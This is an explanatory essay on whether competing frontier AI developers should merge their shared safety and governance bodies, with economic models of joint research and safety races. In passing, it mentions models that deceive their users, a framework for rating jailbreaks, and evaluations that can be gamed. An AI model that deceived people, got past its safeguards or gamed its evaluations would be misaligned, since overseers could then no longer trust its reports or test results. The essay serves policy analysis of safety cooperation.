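# Should competing AI developers pool their safety and governance work in one shared body?

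## What pooling would mean and which shared bodies exist

The companies competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems jointly fund several nonprofit organisations that work on making those systems safe. These organisations write guidance, build tests, award research grants and pass warnings between companies. Each company also has its own safety teams, which work separately on many of the same problems. Should the companies combine more of this work, perhaps in a single organisation, or is it better spread over several?

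Safety work here means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because criminals misuse them, they malfunction, or they act against the wishes of the people in charge of them. Governance means the rules, standards and institutions that constrain how companies develop and release these systems. A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A shared body is an organisation that competing developers fund or run together for safety research, testing, standards or governance. Consolidation means merging several shared bodies, or the matching work of several firms, into one organisation.

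The choice became practical in September 2026, when *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described a reported plan for a new body, SAFA, modelled on the one through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves. SAFA might launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would join many other shared bodies.

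### Six functions and four degrees

People who argue about pooling often have different activities in mind. A shared body can perform six functions. Safety research is the search for methods nobody has yet, such as a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare models' results. Standards specify what a careful developer does and when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Testing and audit apply a benchmark or a standard to a particular model or company and produce a verdict. Incident exchange means telling rivals about an attack, a flaw or an accident soon enough for them to act on it. An agreement on pace is a joint decision to slow, stagger or pause the training or release of new models.

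These functions require very different concessions from the companies. A company gives up little when a shared body does research or builds a benchmark, because the results are usually public and the company can use or ignore them. Testing requires more, because testers need access to a model, often before its release. An agreement on pace constrains the companies' product schedules, which they compete over.

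How far the companies pool any of this is a separate choice, and here there are four degrees. At the lowest, companies exchange information and nothing else; each keeps its own staff, budget and conclusions. In April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, those three firms were comparing notes on "adversarial distillation", the practice of training a cheap model on the answers of a rival's model without permission. (Such an exchange can protect revenue as well as safety. US officials reportedly put the cost of the practice to American developers at billions of dollars of profit a year.)

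In a joint project, companies pay together for a defined piece of work and keep everything else separate. One example is the AI Safety Fund, which has $12 million for research grants. A common institute is permanent, with a director, employees and an agenda it can pursue between projects. Merger, the highest degree of pooling, dissolves existing organisations, or the matching departments of several firms, into one. The Linux Foundation, a large host of open-source software projects, was formed by merging two organisations in 2007.

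Real arrangements can fall between these degrees. A group called MOSAIC brings together seven organisations, including the US standards agency NIST, that have each issued guidance on securing AI systems. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation that belongs to the group, says the group formed because students who asked which framework to follow got different answers from different respected sources. The members work together on this problem but remain separate organisations.

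Each function can be pooled to any degree. A company might favour merging all benchmark work but accept no more than an exchange of information in research. Six functions and four degrees make twenty-four proposals, and a yes or no to "pooling" does not distinguish between them.

### The bodies that developers already share

Partnership on AI (PAI) was founded in 2016 and has the broadest membership of the relevant bodies. Apple, Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind) supported it at the start with multi-year grants, according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*. Its bylaws require as many directors from nonprofit organisations as from companies, and the directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide individual projects' conclusions. The partner list in the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) has more than a hundred names, including the BBC, UNICEF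 and the American Civil Liberties Union. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are also listed, but Anthropic is not. Companies supplied 53% of the year's revenue and philanthropy 47%.

Because its membership is so mixed, PAI works mostly on AI's effects on society. Its work in 2025 included guidelines on collecting demographic data, an analysis of how 18 organisations had applied its framework for AI-generated media, and a progress report on how developers document their models after release. Observers dispute how much such guidance changes what companies do.

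In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new, much narrower body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), open only to companies that develop frontier models. Their joint statement, published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, praised PAI and MLCommons (a benchmark consortium) and promised to explore working with them. Amazon and Meta joined the FMF in May 2024. The FMF's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, that they have safety reviews which may delay or suspend a release, and that they will support the FMF financially for at least three years.

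That page lists six members. The Frontier Model Forum's home page names only the four founders, but Amazon and Meta are probably still members. Each had a director on the board, according to the December 2025 annual report, and an Amazon executive endorsed a new Forum document in 2026.

Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, and its board is made up of people from the member firms. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025. This is the budget of a small secretariat, although it excludes the hours contributed by the members' own experts. Merging shared bodies of this size would combine modest sums, and the larger safety budgets are almost certainly within the companies.

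The FMF concentrates on severe risks to public safety from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Most of what it produces is guidance. By the end of July 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on topics such as when a model's biological knowledge calls for further safeguards. A more recent document, Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, offers a common scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards. Assessors score a jailbreak on the capability it unlocks, the scope of that capability, how easy the jailbreak is for an attacker to use and how easy it is to find. Since March 2025, the FMF's members have also had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

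MLCommons is an engineering consortium that launched in December 2020 and specialises in measurement. It has more than 125 members and admits companies, academics, nonprofits, government organisations and individuals, according to its *Our Members*. Engineers know it best for MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for how quickly and efficiently hardware and software run AI models. MLCommons counts more than 72,000 MLPerf results so far. Its safety work began later, with a working group on AI risk and reliability formed in November 2023, according to the timeline in its *Our Five Key Principles*.

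The AI Alliance has moved furthest from safety and governance work. IBM and Meta launched it in December 2023 with more than 50 participants to promote open-source AI. Weiss (2023) reported in *Fortune* that its governance structure had yet to be worked out. Its *Leadership* page now describes it as a community for speeding up the use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) in particular fields of business. It still does some work on standards and research, and its legal structure, described below, is a useful example.

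One shared body, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), focuses on security. The standards organisation OASIS Open (2024) announced it in July 2024 to give developers free guidance and tools for building AI systems that resist attack. OASIS Open lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the founding sponsors. Meta became a sponsor in February 2026, when the coalition had more than 40 partner organisations, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026). All six companies on the FMF's membership page have therefore also backed CoSAI. Early in 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) released a taxonomy of security problems in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and took over a Cisco project for securing AI-written code.

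The newest of the six is the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 17 June 2026 under its Joint Development Foundation, an arm that gives standards projects a legal home. Appia's 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as industrial and financial firms such as Siemens, Ericsson and Mastercard, but not Anthropic, Meta or Amazon. International standards for AI tend to be general, and Appia's task is to turn them into criteria that an assessor can check. The specifications come in modules, and companies are meant to be able to reuse evidence from their suppliers. If the supplier of a model has shown that it meets the relevant module, a bank that builds a product on the model can use that evidence and only needs to have its own part assessed. The Linux Foundation also hosts the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), whose 146 members maintain open protocols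 for AI agents.

The table compares the six bodies across the six functions. A dash means that the body does not describe that function as part of its main work.

| Body | Safety research | Benchmarks | Standards | Testing and audit | Incident exchange | Agreement on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Effects of AI on society | – | Voluntary guidance | – | – | – |
| Frontier Model Forum | Grants to outside researchers | Through grantees | Practices for severe risks | Guidance on outside assessment | Among members | – |
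| MLCommons | Data and measurement | Main work | – | Publishes benchmark results | – | – |
| AI Alliance | Open-source projects | – | For open-source AI | – | – | – |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Security | – | Secure development and use | – | – | – |
| Appia Foundation | – | – | Specifications for assessors | Criteria, for others to apply | – | – |

Standards is the most crowded area, with five of the six bodies active in it, and some of their work appears to overlap. The FMF published a brief on security practices for AI agents in June 2026, a few months after CoSAI published its taxonomy for the protocol that many agents use. The Agentic AI Foundation also develops best practices for agents. The FMF has a technical report on third-party assessments, a subject close to Appia's work, but the two bodies serve different readers. FMF reports are for the handful of companies that might train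 a model able to help with a bioweapon, whereas a manufacturer that buys an AI system to inspect parts would look to Appia. It isn't clear that merging the two would reduce what either group has to read.

The other half of the table has fewer entries. Only the FMF exchanges information about incidents, and only among its members. None of the six bodies decides whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. None has a programme for agreeing on pace either. The closest is the FMF's entry rule that a member's own safety review must be able to hold up a release, but each company makes that decision alone.

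Membership is also uneven. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI appear in the FMF, PAI, CoSAI and Appia, while Anthropic appears only in the FMF and CoSAI. Elon Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese developers are missing from the FMF's list of six, PAI's partners, the CoSAI sponsors named above and Appia's initial members.

### Charities and trade associations

A US nonprofit's legal form partly determines what it may do for the companies that fund it. Section 501(c) of the tax code exempts many kinds of organisation from income tax, two of which matter here. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity in the broad American sense, which includes research and educational institutes. It must serve the public, and any benefit to a private company must be incidental. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Lobbying can be only an insubstantial part of its work, and it may not support candidates for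 office.

A 501(c)(6) organisation is a trade association, or "business league", which the IRS, the US tax agency, defines as an association of persons with a common business interest whose purpose is to promote that interest. It may lobby freely on matters related to that purpose, but it may have to either tell members how much of their dues went on lobbying or pay a tax on that amount. Members cannot deduct their dues as charitable gifts but can usually deduct them as a business expense, apart from the share that paid for lobbying. The association's earnings must not benefit any individual member, and IRS examiners look for signs that it serves only a segment of its line of business. The status of a forum with six members could therefore depend on whether frontier AI counts as its own line of business.

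PAI is a charity that accepts its main corporate funding only as general support, so that a company cannot tie the money to a programme it likes. The FMF is a trade association that, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, does not lobby, although the law would allow it to. (It does comment on the plans of US agencies, and it testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026.) The AI Alliance has both a charity, which runs open-source research projects, and a trade association, which the AI Alliance says handles "open-source AI advocacy and policy". Anyone who wanted to merge PAI with the FMF would have to give up either the freedom to lobby or the charitable status, or keep two legal entities under one name, as the AI Alliance does.

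### Best shots and weakest links

Whether one body works better than several depends largely on how separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) is the classic treatment. Economists had usually assumed that the supply of a public good (something that benefits everyone, including those who did not pay) is the sum of what each party contributes, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Hirshleifer analysed two other rules. In a best-shot problem, the outcome depends on the single best effort, so X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). His example was a ring of missile batteries around a city, all firing at one incoming warhead, where a single hit is enough. In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends on the smallest effort, so X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). His example was a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over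 the lowest stretch no matter how high the others are.

Suppose five developers put in safety efforts of 9, 6, 6, 5 and 2. The outcome is 9, the highest effort, if the problem is best-shot, and 2, the lowest, if it is weakest-link. One more unit of effort from the developer at 9 raises the best-shot outcome to 10 but doesn't change the weakest-link outcome. If the extra unit comes from the developer at 2 instead, the weakest-link outcome rises to 3 and the best-shot outcome stays at 9.

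AI safety has problems of both kinds. The Virology Capabilities Test is a small best-shot case. Its 322 questions measure how well a model can help someone fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. One group, SecureBio, built it with money from the AI Safety Fund, and any developer's safety team can now use it. A dependable method for detecting deception in a model would be a much larger best-shot case. Theft is a weakest-link problem. If six companies each have a model that could help design a pathogen, and five guard theirs perfectly, a thief only has to steal from the sixth.

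The incentives also differ. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary effort falls short most in best-shot problems, because everyone can wait for somebody else to make the winning attempt. The shortfall is smaller in his model of weakest-link problems, because a party that slackens also worsens its own outcome. But this depends on the parties being fairly alike. No party in the model provides more protection than it wants for itself, so the one that cares least limits the protection everyone gets. AI companies do not all worry about the same risks to the same degree.

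A shared body could stop developers waiting for one another to find a new method and fund an attempt properly, though it might back the wrong one. A club of the most careful developers does little to prevent a theft or an accident, however good its papers are, unless it brings in the least careful developer and changes what that company does. The gaps in the membership lists therefore matter far more for prevention than for research. Standards and benchmarks don't fit neatly into either category, because part of their value comes from everyone using the same ones.

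The question therefore needs a separate answer for each function: research, benchmarks, standards, testing, incident exchange and pace. For each, would one body lower the risk of serious harm more than several would, and how far should the pooling go?

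## Duplicated work and the economics of joint research

The most common argument for a shared body is that developers could pay the fixed costs of research once instead of separately. Suppose six developers need a test of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. Designing the test costs $5 million, and running it on one developer's model costs $500,000. If each developer works alone, the six spend $33 million in total. If they share one design, they spend $8 million. In general, n developers save (n − 1)F, where F is the cost of designing the test. The saving is much smaller if most of the cost comes from adapting the test to each model. If the design cost $500,000 and adapting and running it cost $5 million per model, working alone would still cost $33 million, but sharing would cost $30.5 million.

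Specialists are also scarce. A good test of this kind takes people who understand both AI models and power grids. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimated that a few hundred people work at the nonprofits and government institutes that specialise in testing frontier models, not counting the companies' own safety staff. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, had about 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had 15 to 20. Sharing lets every developer use what one of them has built, though it doesn't add to the number of specialists.

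The last part of the argument concerns spillovers, the benefits that rivals get from a firm's research without paying for it. If a company develops a way to detect deception in models and publishes it, its rivals can use the method too. Because the company pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, it has a reason to spend too little. If the rivals fund the work together, whoever sets the budget has a reason to count the benefit to every member.

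Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that shared computing power would let smaller developers run tests they could not otherwise afford. But he focuses mainly on direct agreements between companies, which he thinks allow deeper technical cooperation than a body like the FMF. Efficiency is a reason to share work, but companies can share much of it without a new organisation.

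### Where the same work happens more than once

Evaluation suites, the collections of tests that developers run on their models, are the clearest case of duplicated work. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks. Their number had grown faster than agreement on what the metrics mean, who maintains the benchmarks and how to choose between them. Many of the benchmarks measure different things, but a developer can't easily find out which ones cover separate risks and which repeat the same assumptions.

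The results are also hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found no single protocol that covered several aspects of safety and that evaluators had applied consistently to the leading models. The HarmBench and StrongREJECT tests have standardised important parts of the work, such as checking whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Some subjects get too little attention while others get too much. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which examined whether benchmarks can show compliance with EU rules, recommended that benchmark designers cover neglected capabilities before making further small improvements to tests of well-covered behaviour. A shared budget could pay for tests of those neglected capabilities and for maintaining existing benchmarks, which brings a researcher less credit than creating a new one.

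Safety frameworks, in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards, have led to a different kind of repetition. The UK's AI Safety Institute, METR and the FMF each analysed what the companies' frameworks have in common, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), while AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI each scored or rated them. One list of common elements would probably have been enough for most readers. Separate scores are more useful than separate lists, because disagreements between graders show how much a score depends on who gave it.

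Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, is only partly duplicated across developers. A library of known attacks is expensive to assemble and useful to every developer, but somebody still has to try the attacks on each new model. A second team may also find weaknesses the first one missed. Felstead recommends that companies test each other's models partly because each company has its own blind spots.

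The situation is similar for interpretability tools, which researchers use to trace what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Companies could share the software and methods, but using them requires access to a model's inner workings, which companies guard closely. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work overlaps. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies hold most of the privileged information and largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing and what the public learns. Unless companies give up some of that control, a shared body could build the tools but could rarely use them on the most important models.

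Repeating work is valuable when the second attempt could produce a different answer, but not when two teams write the same software to run the same test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that simple choices in experimental design can greatly change the results of evaluations of a model's values. If two teams with different designs reach the same conclusion, it is less likely to be a product of the test. The document also warns that developers may game evaluations, which is easier when there is only one suite. Parallel attempts at an unsolved problem are also valuable because one may succeed where the others fail.

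A good division of labour would therefore be to build and maintain tests jointly but have several teams run them and interpret the results. Evaluators took a small step towards common methods, without merging, when they set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate on standards.

### When rivals do more research together

Pooling also changes how much research companies choose to do. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) provides the standard model of this. In the model, two identical firms sell the same product. Each first decides how much research to do, which lowers the cost of making each unit, and then decides how much to produce.

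Each firm does an amount x of research, which costs it γx²/2, so a larger γ means the cost of research rises more steeply. If one firm's research lowers its own unit cost by $1, it lowers its rival's by β dollars, where β, the spillover, is between 0 and 1. The slope b is how fast the price falls as the firms sell more. K is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the unit cost before any research, so a larger K means a more profitable market.

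If the firms choose their research separately, each does

x = K(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose it together to maximise their joint profit, but still compete for customers, each does

x = K(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

The table shows the results for b = 1 and γ = 2. The last column shows the amount that would be best for the firms and their customers combined, calculated from another formula in the same paper.

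| Spillover β | Each firm alone | Each firm, choosing together | Best for firms and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26K | 0.16K | 0.47K |
| 0.5 | 0.22K | 0.22K | 0.86K |
| 0.8 | 0.18K | 0.31K | 2.37K |

Cooperation raises research only if β is above 0.5. Each unit of research by firm 2 lowers firm 1's unit cost by β, which increases firm 1's output by 2β/3b. It also lowers firm 2's own unit cost by 1, which makes firm 2 a stronger competitor and reduces firm 1's output by 1/3b. The net effect on firm 1's output is (2β − 1)/3b, which is positive when β is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. A firm acting alone ignores this effect, but partners take it into account, so they do more research when it helps the other firm and less when it hurts.

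The paper also considers firms that cooperate on everything, including how much to sell. At β = 0.8, each firm then does 0.38K of research, the most of the three arrangements, but together they sell only 0.84K units. Customers do best when the firms cooperate on research but compete on products, in which case they sell 1.04K units. Without any cooperation, they sell 0.88K.

In a later correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) wrote that β depends on the type of research and the terms of the agreement. General, early-stage research spills over more than work on a specific application, and β reaches 1 when firms have integrated laboratories and use all the results. Pooling can therefore raise the spillover as well as respond to it. Two firms with β = 0.2 would each do 0.26K of research alone. If they set up a common laboratory, which raises β to 1, and choose the budget together, the figure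 rises to 0.40K. If they share everything but each firm decides how much to contribute, it falls to 0.14K, since each can wait for the other to pay. According to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*, later theory also finds that a joint laboratory yields the most useful research when its members commit to a budget together and the least when they don't. A shared safety institute that let each member decide how much to contribute would repeat the second design.

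D'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their analysis "very partial", and several of its assumptions fit safety research badly. In their model, companies benefit from research because it lowers production costs. Safety research is valuable mainly because it prevents harm, and much of that harm would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Companies do not count harm to those people when they set a joint budget, so developers may do too little safety research even if they cooperate perfectly.

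The threshold of 0.5 is also doubtful here. Partners in the model cut research at low β because each firm's research takes business from the other. A test for dangerous biological knowledge wins hardly any customers from a rival, so partners have little such reason to cut research on it. An accident at one company could also bring restrictions on all of them, which gives each a stake in its rivals' safety even if it learns nothing from their research. For such work, cooperation probably raises research at spillovers well below 0.5. But where safety attracts customers, as when a bank picks the model that is hardest to trick, a developer with a better defence has good reason to keep it secret.

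The model also leaves out duplicated work. In it, the firms' efforts always add to one another and research has no economies of scale, so the saving from paying a fixed cost once would come on top of everything in the table. Finally, the model has two identical firms that both join, whereas frontier developers are more numerous and less alike, and not all of them join.

### What happened when chip makers pooled research

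The most prominent test of these ideas in the United States is SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip makers formed in 1987 while Japanese producers were taking their market share. Congress had relaxed antitrust law for joint research in 1984. The current version of that statute could also cover AI safety projects, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). SEMATECH had about $200 million a year, almost half of it from the Defense Department. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The members also lent the consortium about 220 of its 400 technical staff. It worked on manufacturing methods and equipment, which all of them needed, and its bylaws prohibited it from selling chips.

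Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared members' research spending with that of other American firms in the industry, using data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 firms, including six of the 14 members. They controlled for each firm's usual spending, its spending in the previous year, its age, and industry-wide changes in each year. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. A figure in the middle of that range implies a cut of about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

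This cut was relative to what members would otherwise have spent. Their average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%.

Irwin and Klenow thought the most likely explanation was that members had stopped repeating each other's work and were getting the same knowledge for less money. They asked all 14 members about it, and five replied. Two said SEMATECH had let them spend less by making their research more efficient, and three said it hadn't changed their total spending. Intel reportedly believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year.

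If they were right, their figures give a rough idea of how much work was duplicated. The $300 million cut was in members' total spending, which included about $100 million in dues, so their in-house research fell by about $400 million while SEMATECH spent $200 million. Each dollar of joint research therefore replaced about two dollars of the members' own, whereas it could have replaced fourteen if all 14 members had been doing identical work.

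Alternatively, the members may have learned less. Flamm and Wang point out that firms that plan research together may do less of it if spillovers are small, as in the first row of the table above. Spending figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, and neither can profits. Irwin and Klenow found that members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 points relative to other firms, but cutting research raises profits for a while whether or not the firms learn less. Productivity would be better evidence, but their estimates of it were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

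The size of the cut is also in some doubt. When Flamm and Wang re-ran the analysis on the original data, they could not reproduce many of the published results. In one regression, the effect of membership was −0.01 instead of −1.04. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors. The effect was no longer statistically significant among makers of a broad range of chips, a group that included all six members. It became significant again in some estimates when Flamm and Wang added more specialised chip makers. Their own larger sample, which ran to 1998, gave even less precise results. Some reduction seems likely, but $300 million is a rough figure.

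The best sign that members benefited is that they kept paying after government funding ended in 1996, and contributed more than they had before.

### What made Japanese consortia work

SEMATECH was a single consortium, so we can't tell from its history which features of a joint project matter. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) covers about 145 consortia, all formed in Japan with some government involvement between 1980 and 1992. They counted each firm's patents in its consortium's technologies before, during and after the project, and compared participants with similar firms that had not taken part. In the strictest comparison, participation raised patenting by about 5%. That comparison used US patents because Japanese firms sought them only for their more promising ideas.

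Some consortia did much better than others. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured how close the members were in technology, by comparing the fields in which they held patents, and how often they competed in 591 product markets. Consortia whose members were closer in technology, which was used as a proxy for potential spillovers, had better results. In one estimate, technological closeness one standard deviation above average was associated with about 14% more patents, and one standard deviation more product competition with about 8% fewer. The benefit of technological closeness held up in their most demanding test. The harm from product competition was not statistically significant in that test, and it disappeared in a smaller sample.

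Consortia also did better when their research was more basic. Budget size made little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara took this to mean that design matters more than money, though they admit that their spending data were poor. Centralisation made no clear difference either, but their measure of it came from a survey of research managers and covered only 53 consortia, so they could have missed a modest effect. They should still have seen some sign of any large gains from concentrating research in one place.

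Companies did not always share as the organisers hoped. The consortium owned many of the patents from joint work, and members' patenting rose sharply around the time the average project ended. The authors suspect that firms were holding back discoveries until they could own them. When firms saw commercial promise in a technology, they often ran their own parallel programme, so pooling reduced duplication least where the results were most valuable.

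Frontier AI developers have traits in common with members of both the most and the least successful of these consortia. They train similar models by similar methods, so one company's discovery is likely to be useful to the others, but they also sell chat assistants and coding tools to the same customers. The Japanese evidence that similar technology helps is stronger than the evidence that competing for customers hurts, and developers can reduce the harm by choosing what to pool. SEMATECH's members shared work on equipment that none of them sold. The AI equivalents are tests for dangerous capabilities, software for running them, and basic methods for studying what a model is doing. A filter that blocks attackers without annoying paying customers is much closer to the product, so a company would probably keep its best version to itself. The Japanese results are based on patents, which are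 a poor measure of safety, so they are a better guide to how rivals behave in a joint project than to how much the project would reduce risk.

### Does a joint body replace members' own safety work?

If chip makers reduced their own research after joining SEMATECH, an AI company might likewise shrink its safety team after joining a shared safety institute. The reduction was harmless for the chip makers as long as they learned as much as before, but an AI company's safety team also does work that no outside institute can easily take over, such as checking an unreleased model during training.

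In Japan, by contrast, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) found in *Japanese Research Consortia* that firms which often took part in consortia spent more on research as a result and also got more out of it. They allowed for the possibility that firms with more productive research were more likely to join. In an earlier version (1997), they traced part of the gain to knowledge that passed between members.

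Joint research can increase private research when one builds on the other. Flamm and Wang give an example, to which I have added illustrative numbers. Two companies each need $10 million of preliminary work before they can start a $5 million project that would bring in $12 million. Alone, each would spend $15 million to earn $12 million, so neither begins. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $10 million in total and makes a $2 million profit, and their combined research spending rises from nothing to $20 million. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* reaches a similar result in a formal model where firms do joint and private research at the same time. Each kind makes the other more productive, and the joint share of research is between 20% and 80%, rising with spillovers.

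Whether a shared body would replace its members' own safety work depends on what it produces. A finished test suite would replace the one each company would otherwise have built, which is the purpose of sharing it. A new method for examining models would give in-house teams more to do, because each company would have to apply it to its own systems.

SEMATECH's budget equaled about 6% of the research spending of the firms in Irwin and Klenow's sample. The FMF currently has $3 million a year, too little for any large developer to dissolve a safety team and rely on it. The risk that companies would cut their own safety work is greater with a body that has hundreds of millions of dollars. Its founders could require each member to pay fixed dues, maintain its own safety spending, and publish figures for both. Companies would then be tempted to relabel ordinary product work as safety, so the members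 would need an agreed definition of what counts and an outside auditor to apply it.

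## Whether cooperation relieves competitive pressure on safety

Joint research makes safety work cheaper, but a company may still skip a test it can easily afford if waiting for the results would let a rival release first. Supporters of shared bodies hope that cooperation would also ease this pressure.

### The collective-action argument

Companies ordinarily have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that these incentives are weaker for AI. Customers can rarely judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. Being first may also bring customers, data and skilled staff that latecomers can't win back. When one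 company cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs, which may leave all the companies in the same order as before but with riskier systems.

Each company would therefore accept more caution if the others did too, but none wants to be cautious alone. Askell and colleagues call this a collective-action problem. The table shows one company's payoffs in a simple two-company version with illustrative numbers.

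| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Company hurries | 4 | 2 |

The company gains 1 by hurrying, whatever its rival does. If both companies therefore hurry, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it could have had.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust one another, gain a lot if all of them cooperate, lose a lot if none do, lose little if rivals don't return their restraint, and gain little by exploiting their rivals' restraint. With the table's current values, trust doesn't help, because a company does better by hurrying even if it is certain its rival will be careful. But suppose hurrying past a careful rival is worth only 2.5 instead of 4. Caution is then the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If being careful alone is also worth 1.5 instead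 of 1, a likelihood above one-half is enough. A shared body would therefore have to build trust and also make cheating less rewarding, for instance by exposing it quickly.

The argument depends on a real advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, and they say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios. Drug companies also race to market, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability and market forces keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by making it expensive for them to sell unsafe drugs.

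Later papers disagree about the payoffs of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not in a developer's own interest, because it raises several risks, its rewards may be smaller than they look, and it makes opponents more likely to race. If so, better advice would help some developers more than a pact would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, so the harm appears in every payoff and cancels out when a player decides whether to wait or deploy. The size of the catastrophe therefore has no effect on how hard players race. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one developer's restraint lowers the risk or only lets another developer take it. If it only lets another developer take it, a shared body that only published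 warnings would not slow anyone down.

### How teams choose risk in a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the argument into a formal model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI works, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

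Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance at

s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk.

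Finally, suppose that every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader wins with s = 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

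The table gives the average risk of disaster for µ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity e | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams. (More teams can lower it when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.) They therefore suggest that groups should merge, and that sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims could reduce enmity. But a shared safety body leaves just as many developers in the race. It could only help by making rivals less hostile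 or by supporting an agreement between them.

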